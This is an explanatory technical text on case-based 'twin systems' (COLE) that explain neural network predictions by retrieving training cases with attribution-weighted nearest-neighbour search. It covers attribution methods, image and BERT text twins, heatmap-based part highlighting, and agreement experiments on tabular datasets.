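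Even a method with good axioms involves choices that affect which cases are retrieved. Suppose a bank's network scores a loan by whichever is lower, the applicant's income or their collateral, each measured in suitable units. One applicant has income 1 and collateral 3, and another has income 3 and collateral 1, so both score 1. Integrated Gradients credits the whole score to the lower value, so the contribution vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the two applicants are 1.41 apart. RevealCancel, a variant of DeepLIFT that treats positive and negative effects separately, credits each feature with half, so both vectors are (0.5, 0.5) and the applicants are identical. A loan officer could reasonably want either result, because the applicants have the same score but one is held back by income and the other by collateral. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these two ways of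 dividing the credit "somewhat subjective".

*Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) argues that gradient-based methods in general cannot accurately capture conflicts between features. Where that is true, COLE would inherit the error for the query and for every stored case.

The choice of reference affects COLE less than it affects a heatmap. In a linear model, moving the reference shifts the contributions of every case by the same amount, so the distances between cases don't change. The same holds when features act separately, as in the house network with Integrated Gradients. When features interact, the distances can change, and a poor reference can change which case is nearest. Kenny and Keane used a black reference for Integrated Gradients and a reference activation of zero for DeepLIFT. For images, such a reference is an empty picture, but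 for a table of patients or borrowers it may describe a person who could not exist. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend using domain knowledge to choose the reference, by asking what one wants to measure differences against.

### The algorithm

COLE needs a trained network, a case base, and an attribution function. For one input, the function returns a table with a row for each output unit and a column for each feature. The rest is short:

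1. For each training case, ask the network for its prediction. If the output layer is a softmax, which turns the logits of several classes into probabilities that add up to one, take the row for the predicted class. If the output is a single sigmoid unit, which turns one logit into the probability of one of two classes, take the only row there is.
2. Store that row as the case's contribution vector.
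3. Do the same for the query.
4. Run an unweighted k-NN search for the stored vectors closest to the query's, and show the user the original cases they belong to.

A case's contribution vector depends on the network's prediction, not on the case's true label. If a patient in the training data was healthy but the network classifies them as ill, their vector contains each feature's contribution to the prediction "ill".

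Shrikumar and colleagues give a reason to compute contributions to the logit instead of the probability. Take a sigmoid output whose logit is the sum of two features, with references of zero. At the reference the probability is 0.5. An input of (50, 0) raises it almost to 1, so the two features contribute about 0.5 and 0 to the probability. An input of (200, 0) gives nearly the same contributions, although its logit is four times as high. A search for similar cases based on contributions to the probability would therefore place a network's most confident cases close together even when their logits differ widely, while contributions to the logit would preserve those differences. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, which applies LRP to the way people walk, also removes the softmax layer before computing contributions.

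Most of the computation happens once, before any query. On a laptop, Kenny and Keane needed about 40 seconds to compute the contributions for 67,557 positions from the game Connect-4 with 126 features each, and about 6,600 seconds (nearly two hours) for 60,000 small photographs with 1,000 features each. After that, weighting a single query took less than 30 seconds and the search took less than 0.05 seconds.

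Other programmers have since built COLE into their tools, including Xplique, an open-source library for explaining neural networks. Its documentation page, *COLE*, describes a search on the product $A(x)\odot x$, where $A(x)$ is an attribution map and $\odot$ multiplies the two feature by feature. By default $A(x)$ is the gradient, so the product is gradient times input. The formula does not suit every method the library offers. An attribution from Integrated Gradients already includes the feature's value, so multiplying by $x$ again would give $w_i x_i^2$ in a linear model. The documentation also states that the original paper found the gradient product to be the best version, but the DeepLIFT version came first in Kenny and Keane's 2019 tests.

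### What the distance guarantees

Many networks compute their logits by applying a linear output layer to the activations of the last hidden layer. If COLE uses those activations as its features, it needs no attribution method, because the contribution of unit $j$ to the logit of class $c$ is $w_{jc}h_j$, the unit's activation times the weight connecting it to that logit. Kenny and Keane describe this product as sufficient. Ancona and colleagues' result for linear models implies that all three attribution methods reduce to this product when the reference is zero.

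Suppose the network predicts class $c$ for both a query $q$ and a stored case $x$. The distance between their contribution vectors is then

$$d(q,x) = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_{jc}^2\,\big(h_j(q)-h_j(x)\big)^2}\,.$$

This is Caruana's comparison of hidden activations with weights added. The weights are the same for all cases that the network assigns to class $c$ but differ between classes. So within a class, COLE on the last hidden layer is a global scheme, and its sensitivity to the region of the data comes from the earlier layers.

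A small distance limits how far apart the two logits can be. Write $\delta_j$ for the difference between the two contributions of unit $j$. The bias is the same for both cases and cancels, so the difference between the logits is the sum of the $\delta_j$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$|z_c(q)-z_c(x)| = \Big|\sum_{j=1}^{n}\delta_j\Big| \le \sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\delta_j^2} = \sqrt{n}\;d(q,x).$$

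With 128 units the factor is about 11.3, so two cases at a distance of 0.1 have logits at most 1.13 apart. The gap reaches this limit only if every contribution differs by the same amount in the same direction. Differences in opposite directions cancel, which makes the gap smaller.

The inequality also holds for deeper networks if the contributions add up to the output minus a fixed reference output, as they do with Integrated Gradients and, in networks that don't multiply signals, with DeepLIFT. It does not hold for LRP, which put the houses at locations 0 and 8 at distance zero although their prices differed by €100,000.

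Two cases can have the same output but different contributions. In the house network, a house with location 4 and floorspace 3 and another with location 1 and floorspace 9 both cost €310,000, but their contributions are (80, 30) and (20, 90), which are 85 apart. COLE therefore has the advantage of separating houses that the output-based measure of Olsson and colleagues would treat as identical.

If a network has a single sigmoid output, the sign of its logit determines the class. The bound therefore guarantees that the network puts a query and its neighbour in the same class if the query's logit is further from zero than $\sqrt{n}$ times the distance between them. With a softmax, the class also depends on the logits of the other classes, which the bound does not cover.

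### Activations against contributions

Keane and colleagues report that most methods of explanation by example instead search on activations without weighting them. *Obtaining Example-based Explanations From Deep Neural Networks* is a recent example. It uses a k-NN classifier to predict from the network's latent features, so the neighbours are the cases responsible for the prediction.

An invented network shows how the two kinds of search can give different results. It has three units in its last hidden layer, two classes and no biases. The weights are (3, 0, 1) to the logit of class A and (0, 0.5, 3) to the logit of class B. The case base holds two cases, P and R.

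| | Activations | Logit A | Logit B | Predicted class | Contributions to predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | (1, 1, 0.2) | 3.2 | 1.1 | A | (3, 0, 0.2) |
| P | (1, 0, 0.2) | 3.2 | 0.6 | A | (3, 0, 0.2) |
| R | (0.6, 1, 0.7) | 2.5 | 2.6 | B | (0, 0.5, 2.1) |

Measured on activations, the query is 1.0 from P and 0.64 from R, so the search retrieves R. The user would see a case from class B as the explanation for a prediction of class A. Measured on contributions, the distances are 0 and 3.59, so the search retrieves P. The activation distance counts the second unit in full, although that unit has no effect on logit A, and gives no extra importance to the first unit, whose weight is three times that of the third. Part of the 3.59 comes from using B's weights for R. With A's weights for both cases, R's distance would be 1.3, and P would still be nearest.

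Activations also depend on the scale of each hidden unit, which training does not fix in any meaningful way. An activation search can therefore return different cases even when the network's predictions are the same. If the units are ReLUs, one can divide the second unit's incoming weights, and its bias if it has one, by ten and multiply its outgoing weights by ten without changing the function the network computes. But the second unit's activation is now 0.1 for the query and for R, and still 0 for P. The activation distance to P falls from 1.0 to 0.1 while the distance to R stays at 0.64, so the search retrieves P instead of R. The contributions do not change, because the two factors of ten cancel.

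Contribution distances also depend on details of the network that don't affect its output. For example, replacing a unit with two copies, each with half the outgoing weight, leaves the network's function unchanged, but the two copies together add half as much to the squared contribution distance as the original unit did.

Keane and colleagues attribute two effects to the use of contributions: the nearest neighbours tend to be in the class that the network predicts for the query, and the features important to the prediction are similar in the query and its neighbours. The example fits both claims, but the second claim doesn't cover features that support another class. The second unit supports class B, and it is fully active for the query but inactive for P. COLE still rates the query and P as identical, although the network's probability for class A is 89 per cent for the query and 93 per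 cent for P.

The omission can be much larger. Suppose the case base also contains a case S with activations (1, 5, 0.2). Its logits are 3.2 for A and 3.1 for B, so the network predicts A with a probability of only 52 per cent. Its contributions to A are again (3, 0, 0.2), at distance zero from the query. COLE therefore cannot choose between P, where the network was confident, and S, where it was almost undecided, although the two would give a user quite different impressions of why the network chose A over B. The activation distance to S is 4, so the simpler method detects a difference here that COLE misses.

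Shrikumar and colleagues propose an adjustment for softmax outputs that would help, although they intended it for heatmaps and Kenny and Keane's algorithm does not include it. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. The adjustment therefore subtracts each feature's average contribution across all classes from its contribution to each class. In the example, the weights for A become (1.5, −0.25, −1) and those for B become (−1.5, 0.25, 1). The query is then 0.25 from P, 1.0 from S and 2.61 from R. P is still the nearest case, but S is no longer tied with it.

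With two classes, the adjusted contributions to a class add up to half its lead over the other class, apart from the biases, so the square-root bound now applies to the lead. With ten classes, they add up to the class's lead over the average logit. This is less informative about the closest rival, which may be the class a user would ask about.

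## Twins for image and text networks

The earlier sections used tables of houses, patients and borrowers, where a column such as floorspace means the same thing in every row. Photographs and sentences have no such columns, so a twin for an image or text network must compare cases by other features. Kenny and Keane take these features from a latent layer of the network.

### Why pixels make poor features

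Pixel values depend on where an object is in the picture. For example, suppose a five-by-five image shows a vertical line one pixel wide, with the line's pixels at 1 and all others at 0. If the line moves one column to the right, ten pixels change, and the straight-line distance between the two images is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. If the line disappears, only five pixels change, and the distance is about 2.2. A k-NN search on pixels would therefore rate a blank image as more similar to the original than an image of the same line one column over.

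COLE has the same fault if it runs on pixels. An attribution method credits the dark pixels for the network's score, so two copies of the line in neighbouring columns share no credited pixels.

*Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023), a survey of methods that explain predictions with training examples, repeats another objection from Hanawa and colleagues. They argue that distances between raw inputs describe the data but reveal little about the model's inner workings. An unweighted pixel search would return the same neighbours for every network trained on the same photographs, even if the networks classified them differently.

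### Choosing the layer

A convolutional neural network (CNN), a common type of network for images, slides small filters across the image. Each filter responds to one pattern, such as an edge in a certain direction, and produces a map of where that pattern occurs. Later layers apply filters to the maps from earlier layers. The last convolutional layer outputs a block of numbers $C$, made up of $d$ maps with $h$ rows and $w$ columns each. Each cell of the $h \times w$ grid corresponds to a part of the image and holds $d$ numbers, one for each map.

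The next layer turns this block into a list of $n$ numbers, which Kenny and Keane use as the features of a case. It may be a pooling layer, which averages each map over the whole grid, or a fully connected layer, in which each unit computes its own weighted sum of all the values in $C$. Average pooling nearly eliminates the problem of the shifted line, because a filter for vertical lines responds just as strongly when the line moves one column over, so the average stays the same.

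*Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning* reports image experiments on CNNs with three convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, the last of which gave the class probabilities. The feature layer was the first fully connected layer, with 128 units in most tests and 1,000 in one. The paper compares this layer to the input columns of a network trained on a table, because it is the first list of features that the classifying part receives from the convolutional part.

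Kenny and Keane could have cut the network at a different layer. With an additive attribution method, the contributions of the units in any layer sum to the logit minus the reference output, so moving the cut only changes how finely the method divides that total. If the cut is at the pixels, the contributions depend on position. If it is at the logit, each case has a single contribution, and two images match whenever their scores match, even if the network reached those scores for different reasons. A layer in between avoids both extremes, but the mathematics doesn't determine which one is best. Kenny and Keane did not compare layers in 2019, and according to Poché and colleagues, it is still unclear whether any feature space or weighting scheme is better than the rest.

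The choice of layer is easy to overlook in software. In the open-source library Xplique, the user can name the layer at which to split the network. By default the library does not split it, so for an image network it searches on the contributions of pixels. The documentation's sample code splits at the last convolutional layer and presents this as the method of the original paper, although Kenny and Keane used the layer after it. The two layers can give different neighbours. On a grid of 7 by 7 cells with 2,048 maps, the convolutional output has 100,352 values, each tied to a position, so a dog on the left of one photograph and the same dog on the right of another may produce quite different values. After pooling, each photograph has 2,048 features and the position of the dog no longer matters.

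### One linear layer: COLE-HP

If only a linear output layer follows the feature layer, the contribution of unit $j$ to class $c$ is $w_{jc}h_j$, as the previous section explained. This version is called COLE-HP, after the Hadamard product, which multiplies two lists element by element. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (Ford and Keane, 2025) describes it as the product of the CNN's activations and its classification weights. Poché and colleagues describe it as the gradient times the features. The two descriptions agree when there is one linear layer, because the gradient of the logit with respect to $h_j$ is then the weight $w_{jc}$. With more layers after the feature layer, the gradient version can still be computed, but it has the saturation problem that made two houses €100,000 apart look identical.

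An invented bird classifier shows what the product keeps and discards. Its last convolutional layer has three maps, each with two by two cells. In one photograph, the first map responds to the bird's head with a value of 4 in the top left cell. The second map responds to the wing's colour and the third to its texture, both with a value of 3 in the bottom right cell. All other values are zero. Averaging each map over its four cells gives the features (1, 0.75, 0.75). If each feature's weight for the class "cardinal" is 4 and there is no bias, the contributions are (4, 3, 3) and the logit is 10.

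A mirror image of the photograph, with the head at the top right and the wing at the bottom left, has the same contributions, so the search would treat it as a perfect match, which is usually desirable. But a scrambled picture with the head below the wing would also be a perfect match if the three maps responded to it as strongly as they do to the photograph. The network's logit for the scrambled picture is also 10, so the twin accurately reflects a weakness of the network.

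### Several layers, and a frozen network

Kenny and Keane's own CNNs had two more layers after the feature layer, so they could not use the simple product. Instead, they used DeepLIFT to trace contributions from the logit of the predicted class back to the feature layer. The rest of the procedure is the same as for tables, with a vector of 128 or 1,000 contributions for each image. As a control, they ran a k-NN search on the activations of the same layer, which agreed with the network less often than the twin did on every dataset.

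In the last of their image tests, they used an existing CNN instead of training one. The network, InceptionResNetV2, has 572 layers and was trained by its developers on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. They ran the small photographs of CIFAR-10, which fall into ten classes such as ships and frogs, through this network without adjusting it, then trained a standard three-layer network on the resulting features. Engineers often reuse networks this way when they have too little data or computing power to train a large one.

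The twin needs little computation because DeepLIFT only has to work back through the small network. The contributions describe how the small network uses the 1,000 features, but they don't explain how the 572 frozen layers produced those features.

Weighting matters more here than in a network trained for the task. InceptionResNetV2 learned to tell apart many classes, and many distinctions that help with dog breeds are useless for telling a dog from a lorry. A search on activations gives every feature full weight, whereas a search on contributions gives almost none to features that the small network barely uses. Kenny and Keane found a larger gap between the two searches in this test than in any other. They expected both searches to match the network more closely if the large network were also trained on CIFAR-10.

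### A twin for text

In 2019, Keane and Kenny named sequence models, which process text in order, as a direction for future work. Their 2021 article in *Knowledge-Based Systems* extended twins to text with a twin for BERT, a language network that Google released in 2018.

Words make poor features for much the same reason as pixels. "A dull film" and "a boring movie" share only one word but mean the same thing, while "not a dull film" contains every word of "a dull film" and means the opposite. BERT splits a text into words and word fragments, puts a marker in front of them, and computes a list of numbers for each position. Every layer mixes information from other positions into each list. To build a classifier, a programmer usually adds one linear output layer that uses only the numbers at the marker, then trains the whole network on labelled texts. The standard version of BERT has 768 numbers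 at the marker, however long the text is.

A classifier of this design meets the condition for COLE-HP, with the 768 numbers at the marker as the features of a case. Cutting the network at this point also avoids a problem with DeepLIFT, whose contributions stop adding up properly in networks that multiply signals together, as BERT's layers do when they mix information between positions. Only the linear layer is left after the cut, so the products add up exactly to the logit minus the bias.

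In a classifier for film reviews, the 768 numbers at the marker may partly encode the film's genre or the review's length. If this information has little weight in the decision between positive and negative, it hardly affects a search on contributions. The nearest case to an enthusiastic review of a horror film could then be an enthusiastic review of a romantic comedy. That neighbour reflects the network's decision better than a hostile review of another horror film would, but a reader may wonder what the two enthusiastic reviews have in common, since the numbers have no labels and do not correspond to particular words.

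### Costs and software

Kenny and Keane's preparation took about 0.6 milliseconds per Connect-4 position and 0.11 seconds per CIFAR-10 photograph with 1,000 features. At the CIFAR-10 rate, a million photographs would take about 31 hours on their laptop. COLE-HP needs less computation because it uses only the activations and one multiplication per feature. The contributions for 60,000 photographs are 60 million numbers, or about 240 megabytes at four bytes each.

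The search was quick in their tests, but a plain search compares the query with every stored case, so the time grows with the case base. Poché and colleagues warn that this rules out a plain search on very large datasets, though faster methods exist. They also point out that where training data are sparse, the nearest case may be far away and of doubtful relevance. A k-NN search always returns $k$ cases, so users can't tell a close match from a remote one unless they see the distances.

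Xplique's version of COLE accepts tables, time series and images, and lets the user replace straight-line distance with alternatives such as cosine distance, which compares only the direction of two vectors. Papernot and McDaniel used cosine distance to search activations. When applied to contributions, however, cosine distance discards information about confidence. The contribution vectors (3, 0, 0.2) and (30, 0, 2) have a cosine distance of zero, but they sum to logits of 3.2 and 32, ignoring biases. Cosine distance therefore doesn't guarantee that nearby cases have similar logits, as straight-line distance does.

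### Marking the part that matters

A user who is shown a neighbouring image still has to work out why it counts as similar. Poché and colleagues give the example of two objects that are both red and round, where a person may think the colour made them similar when the model relied on the shape. In 2019, Kenny and Keane addressed this problem with the feature activation map (FAM), a heatmap laid over the query and its neighbours.

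To make a FAM, one first finds the unit in the feature layer that contributes most to the predicted class. Each value in the block $C$ is then multiplied by the weight that connects it to that unit, and the products are added up over the $d$ maps:

$$\text{FAM}(i,j)=\sum_{k=1}^{d} W_{ijk}\,C_{ijk}.$$

Here $W_{ijk}$ is the weight from row $i$, column $j$ and map $k$ to the chosen unit. The result is a small grid, which the program enlarges to the size of the image. In one of Kenny and Keane's examples, a CNN correctly classified a handwritten "4", and the FAMs of the query and its three neighbours all highlighted the top of the digit. Kenny and Keane concluded that the gap between the upper strokes was the main feature that made it a "4". The nearest image from another class was a "9", in which a stroke closes that gap.

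This reading is reasonable, but the heatmap shows only a location. The network could equally have responded to the free ends of the two strokes, which lie in the same place. Rerunning the network with only the gap closed would at least show whether the top of the digit affects the classification.

FAMs adapt an older technique, the class activation map (CAM) of Zhou and colleagues, which covers all the features at once. In a network with average pooling and one linear layer, it is

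$$\text{CAM}_c(i,j)=\sum_{k=1}^{d} w_{kc}\,C_{ijk},$$

and its average over the grid equals the logit, apart from the bias. For the bird photograph, the CAM has a value of 16 in the cell with the head and 24 in the cell with the wing, and the average over the four cells is 10. The strongest single feature is the head, with a contribution of 4, so the FAM highlights the head. Yet the wing contributes 6 in total through two features, and covering it would lower the logit more than covering the head. In a network with hundreds of latent features, the strongest one may account for a small part of the score, and a FAM leaves out the rest.

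Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, revisited FAMs and identified two problems. A FAM cannot separate several distinct parts of an image, and in 2019 nobody had compared FAMs with other heatmaps. They proposed two algorithms that mark a part of the query image and then look for the matching part in a training image.

The first algorithm works on the convolutional output of a CNN:

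1. Compute a heatmap for the query, such as a CAM, and pick the cell with the highest value. Its $d$ numbers, written $\omega_{test}$, describe the part.
2. Retrieve the 50 training images nearest to the query.
3. In each of these images, keep only the cells that matter enough to the prediction. A cell qualifies if its heatmap value is more than $1/\alpha$ times the highest value in that image.
4. Among all the cells that qualify, find the one whose $d$ numbers are closest to $\omega_{test}$ in straight-line distance.
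5. Draw a box around the part in both images.

The user can repeat this for other important cells to mark several parts. Kenny and colleagues illustrate this with a leopard that a network classified as a cheetah. The algorithm marks three parts of the leopard and links each to a similar part of a cheetah in the training data, which suggests that the spots and body shape caused the error.

The image shown to the user may no longer be the nearest case, since any of the 50 may contain the best-matching part. Step 4 also compares plain activations, so two cells can be close because they agree on features that have no weight for the predicted class. COLE avoids this weakness when it compares whole images. In networks with average pooling, a natural remedy would be to multiply each of the $d$ numbers by its weight for the class before comparing.

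The second algorithm cuts images into superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. LIME finds the most important patches of the query. For each one, the program covers the rest of the image, enlarges the patch to full size and runs it through the network to get its latent features. It does the same with the patches of the 50 neighbours, and measures each patch's importance by the logit the network gives when only that patch is visible. The best match is again the closest patch that is important enough, this time with a threshold of $1/\beta$ times the highest importance in its image.

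This method needs only a network with a latent layer followed by a linear output, so it also works for vision transformers, image networks that use the same kind of layers as BERT and have no convolutional maps. It takes about 60 seconds for ten neighbours, compared with two seconds for the CNN algorithm. Kenny and colleagues avoided LIME for the neighbours because running it on all of ImageNet would have taken over a year. Another drawback is that a patch of feathers enlarged to fill the whole frame is unlike anything in the training data, and its latent features may partly reflect that.

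In one of Kenny and colleagues' examples, a network classified a zebra as a fence. The algorithm linked the blue background and the grass to parts of training images labelled "fence", and the researchers conclude that the network had learned to associate these backgrounds with fences. Placing the same zebra in front of a different background would test this directly.

### Testing the highlighted regions

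Kenny and colleagues first tested whether the heatmaps highlight the parts of a query that matter. They covered the highlighted region and measured how far the logit of the predicted class fell, then covered everything else and measured how high the logit stayed. They used the first 500 validation images of ImageNet and CUB-200, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species. The region was the same size for every method.

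CAMs did better than FAMs and gave the most consistent results. When only the chosen region stayed visible, superpixels did best, especially with more than 30 patches per image. This test favours superpixels because the method chooses patches using the same logit that the test measures, which is partly why Kenny and colleagues also tested covering the region. On ImageNet photographs, all the methods did poorly when the regions they chose were covered, and the superpixel methods did worse than random choice. Kenny and colleagues suggest that these photographs contain many objects that help with classification, so covering a small region changes little. They also suspect that a covered superpixel leaves the object's outline visible, whereas the smoother regions from the other methods distort it. If so, the covering test partly measures the shape of the covered patch as well as the importance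 of what was under it.

The second experiment tested whether the network uses the highlighted parts of the training images to learn the classes. If it does, covering them and training the network further should make it worse at classifying new images. Kenny and colleagues covered regions across the training set and trained the network for another 2,500 steps. Accuracy on CUB-200 was 45.86 per cent with superpixel regions covered and 61.55 per cent with random regions covered. On ImageNet the figures were 65.68 and 68.41 per cent. When they covered the training images completely, accuracy fell to the level of random guessing, so 2,500 steps were enough for the network to lose what it had learned.

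The difference of nearly 16 points on the bird photographs is good evidence that the superpixels contain what separates one species from another. The difference of less than three points on ImageNet is much weaker evidence. The superpixel method covered about two thirds of each ImageNet photograph on average, and the network could still classify most test images from what remained.

These figures come from the loosest setting, $\beta=\infty$, which includes every superpixel with a positive score. Kenny and colleagues recommend it because it gave the largest difference from random regions. But a stricter setting hides less of each image, so the network may still be able to learn from what remains, whichever parts are missing. The test can therefore favour a loose threshold even if a strict one would give better matches. With $\beta=\infty$, the threshold also does little to ensure that the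 part marked in the training image was important.

For the CNN algorithm, CAMs beat both FAMs and random regions for values of $\alpha$ between 3 and 20, and Kenny and colleagues recommend 5. In a direct comparison with equal areas covered, CAMs did best, while FAMs and superpixels were about equal. The experiment took about two months on two graphics processors, so they ran it on only one type of network. Kenny and colleagues were testing their own method, but the result counts against FAMs, which two of them had introduced in 2019.

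Kenny and colleagues describe the marked part of a training image as the place where the network learned the feature, but the experiment does not establish that. It covered regions in all the training images at once, so it shows that such regions matter collectively, not that the network learned anything from the cheetah in the box or would have classified the leopard differently without it.

### Ranking by a typical example

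Ford and Keane kept the twin but changed the way it chooses cases. They worked with Kannada-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in the script of Kannada, a language of southern India, and wanted examples that would help people who cannot read the script to spot the network's mistakes. Their method, Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection (FGNS), builds a prototype $P_c$ for each class by taking the median value of every pixel over the class's training images. LIME and a second attribution method then find seven regions that are important for the class. The score of a training image $N$ is

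$$L(N)=\sum_{i=1}^{7}\big\|M^i\odot(N-P_c)\big\|^2,$$

where $M^i$ is 1 inside region $i$ and 0 elsewhere. FGNS shows the user the three images with the lowest scores, which are those that differ least from the prototype in the important regions.

This compares images by their pixels again. That can work for centered digits of similar size, where the median of all the "4"s still looks like a "4", but the median of a thousand dog photographs would be a blur.

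On 50 correct and 50 incorrect classifications, the FGNS cases were on average farther from the query than the COLE-HP cases (6.87 against 4.92) and closer to the prototype (4.14 against 5.55). The second result is almost guaranteed, because FGNS selects images for their closeness to the prototype.

The query affects the formula's result only through its predicted class. Ford and Keane describe the procedure in two ways. In one, FGNS ranks all the training images of that class, so every digit that the network classifies as a "4" gets the same three examples. In the other, COLE-HP first narrows the candidates to images near the query, so the examples can vary with it. Typical examples may well make an error easier to see, and the non-experts in Ford and Keane's study did spot more errors with them. But if every "4" gets the same three images, they illustrate the class and explain little about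 why the network put a particular image in it.

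## Measuring how often the twin and the network agree

A person can work out by hand which stored case a twin should retrieve when the network has three hidden units and its data have two features. But real networks have thousands of connections, and nobody knows the correct feature weights for real data, which is why Olden, Joy and Death used simulations. In *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, Kenny and Keane instead examined how the weights affect predictions. They used the twin's k-NN search to make predictions as well as retrieve cases, and counted how often its prediction matched the network's.

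### Counting the matches

Agreement is the number of test inputs for which the two systems make the same prediction, divided by the number of test inputs $m$:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{q}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_{\text{k-NN}}(q)=\hat y_{\text{net}}(q)\big].$$

The bracket counts as 1 if the predictions match and 0 if they don't, so the score runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose a bank tests a twin on ten loan applicants, and the network is right about eight of them. The twin's k-NN vote matches the network's prediction for nine applicants, including the two that the network gets wrong, so agreement is 0.9. Matching a wrong prediction counts in the twin's favour because the twin is meant to reproduce the network's predictions. On the tenth applicant the network is right and the twin is wrong, so the twin's own accuracy is seven out of ten.

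Comparing accuracies would not do the same job. Another k-NN search might also be right about eight of the ten applicants but make its two mistakes on different people. It would be exactly as accurate as the network and still disagree with it about four applicants, for an agreement of 0.6. High agreement does force the accuracies together, though, since they can only differ through inputs on which the predictions differ:

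$$|\text{accuracy}_{\text{k-NN}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{net}}| \le 1-\text{agreement}.$$

A twin with an agreement of 0.99 is therefore within one percentage point of the network's accuracy.

The twin predicts by a vote of the retrieved cases, so a user would also notice when it disagrees with the network. Poché and colleagues point out that methods for retrieving similar examples do not always check whether the network makes the same prediction for the example as for the query. An example meant to reassure the user is confusing if the network's prediction for it is different.

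In 2000, Shin and colleagues' system compared the same two predictions, but only to decide when to withhold an answer. Kenny and Keane used the comparison to rank weighting schemes. They treated the quality of the retrieved cases as explanations as a separate question and planned user studies to test it.

### The protocol, step by step

The 2019 test runs as follows:

1. Choose datasets with many features on which an unweighted k-NN search is relatively inaccurate.
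2. Train a network on the same data and check that it is more accurate than the unweighted search.
3. Temporarily remove from the case base every training case that the network misclassifies.
4. Extract feature weights or contributions from the network and use them in the k-NN search.
5. Compare the search's predictions on the test data with the network's.

The first two steps leave room for the weights to improve k-NN. A weighting scheme would have little to add if plain k-NN already predicted as well as the network. If the network does better with the same features, it has presumably learned which ones to rely on, and good weights should bring the k-NN predictions closer to the network's.

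The third step is needed because stored cases vote with their true labels. Suppose a past borrower defaulted and a new applicant has identical details, but the network predicts that people with those details will repay. The nearest case votes for default, so the twin disagrees with the network even though the search found a perfect match. If the network misclassified a tenth of the training cases, and these errors were spread evenly, a twin with $k=1$ would disagree with it about a tenth of the time, however good its weights were.

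After the removal, every remaining case has the label that the network predicts for it. Agreement then depends on whether the network assigns a query's neighbours to the same class as the query. Relabelling the misclassified cases with the network's predictions would have served the same purpose without deleting any cases.

Kenny and Keane also ran their experiments with the misclassified cases left in. They report in a footnote, without figures, that agreement was lower overall, as they expected, but that the ranking of the weighting schemes did not change appreciably. This supports the comparison between schemes, but the scores measured without the misclassified cases are higher than a twin would reach in ordinary use, where those cases are kept.

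For the tabular data, the test set made up between 10 and 33 per cent of each dataset, and Kenny and Keane selected splits that would challenge the unweighted search. They did not use cross-validation, in which every case serves as test data in turn, because they only wanted to know how well one system maps onto the other, whatever the split. They chose $k$ for the best general performance across all the schemes while keeping it as low as possible. A low $k$ gives the user fewer neighbours to look at.

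All the schemes for a given dataset use the same split and the same $k$, so comparing them with each other is reasonably fair. Comparing them with the unweighted search is less fair, because a split on which that search performs poorly widens the gap.

### Seven tabular datasets

The first experiment used networks with one hidden layer and seven datasets. Three of the datasets have more than two classes and cover Connect-4 positions, thyroid diagnoses, and nursery school applications. The other four have two classes and are for predicting whether a person has a high income (Adult Census), whether a credit-card customer will default, whether a bank's customer will accept an offer, and whether a tumour is malignant. The last three columns of the table show versions of COLE.

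| Dataset | Features | $k$ | Unweighted | Sensitivity | Perturbation | Connection weights | Local linear model | LRP | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect-4 | 126 | 5 | 0.812 | 0.849 | 0.861 | – | 0.834 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Thyroid Disease | 21 | 5 | 0.988 | 0.985 | 0.974 | – | 0.983 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Nursery | 27 | 1 | 0.790 | 0.966 | 0.943 | – | 0.878 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
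| Adult Census | 16 | 1 | 0.987 | 0.982 | 0.991 | 0.989 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.989 | 0.991 |
| Default of Credit | 24 | 1 | 0.971 | 0.985 | 0.987 | 0.983 | 0.985 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.990 |
| Bank Marketing | 127 | 10 | 0.936 | 0.964 | 0.939 | 0.934 | 0.934 | 0.960 | 0.964 | 0.967 |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 2 | 0.895 | 0.877 | 0.947 | 0.912 | 0.930 | 0.930 | 0.965 | 0.983 |
| Mean | | | 0.911 | 0.944 | 0.949 | 0.954 | 0.933 | 0.979 | 0.987 | 0.990 |

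The three versions of COLE have the highest mean agreement with the network. On Connect-4, the unweighted search disagreed with the network on 188 of every 1,000 positions, while the agreement rate for all three versions of COLE rounded to 1.000. The older schemes agreed with the network more often than the unweighted search did, but less often than COLE.

Feature weights added little where the unweighted search already agreed with the network on nearly all cases. On Adult Census, DeepLIFT raised agreement from 0.987 to 0.991, and perturbation did equally well using one set of weights for all cases. The protocol selects datasets on which unweighted k-NN has low accuracy, but agreement can still be high once the misclassified cases are removed.

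In eight of the 46 comparisons in the table, the weighted search agreed with the network less often than the unweighted one. Four of these were on the thyroid data, where sensitivity, perturbation, the local linear model and LRP all scored below the unweighted search's 0.988. Only DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients never scored below the unweighted search.

Kenny and Keane conclude that local weighting does better on average than global weighting. The table supports this for COLE but not for local weighting as such, because the local linear model has a mean of 0.933, below all three global schemes. One of those three, connection weights, needs a correction before the comparison is fair. It was not designed for softmax outputs, so its mean of 0.954 covers only the four yes-or-no datasets. The means look rather different when the two groups of datasets are separated:

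| Scheme | Mean, three multi-class datasets | Mean, four yes-or-no datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 0.863 | 0.947 |
| Sensitivity | 0.933 | 0.952 |
| Perturbation | 0.926 | 0.966 |
| Connection weights | – | 0.954 |
| Local linear model | 0.898 | 0.960 |
| LRP | 0.994 | 0.967 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | 0.977 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.000 | 0.983 |

On the yes-or-no datasets, connection weights barely improved on the unweighted search, and the local linear model did slightly better than both connection weights and sensitivity. The local linear model's low overall mean comes from Connect-4 and Nursery, possibly because it applies the weights fitted around the query to every stored case, however far away.

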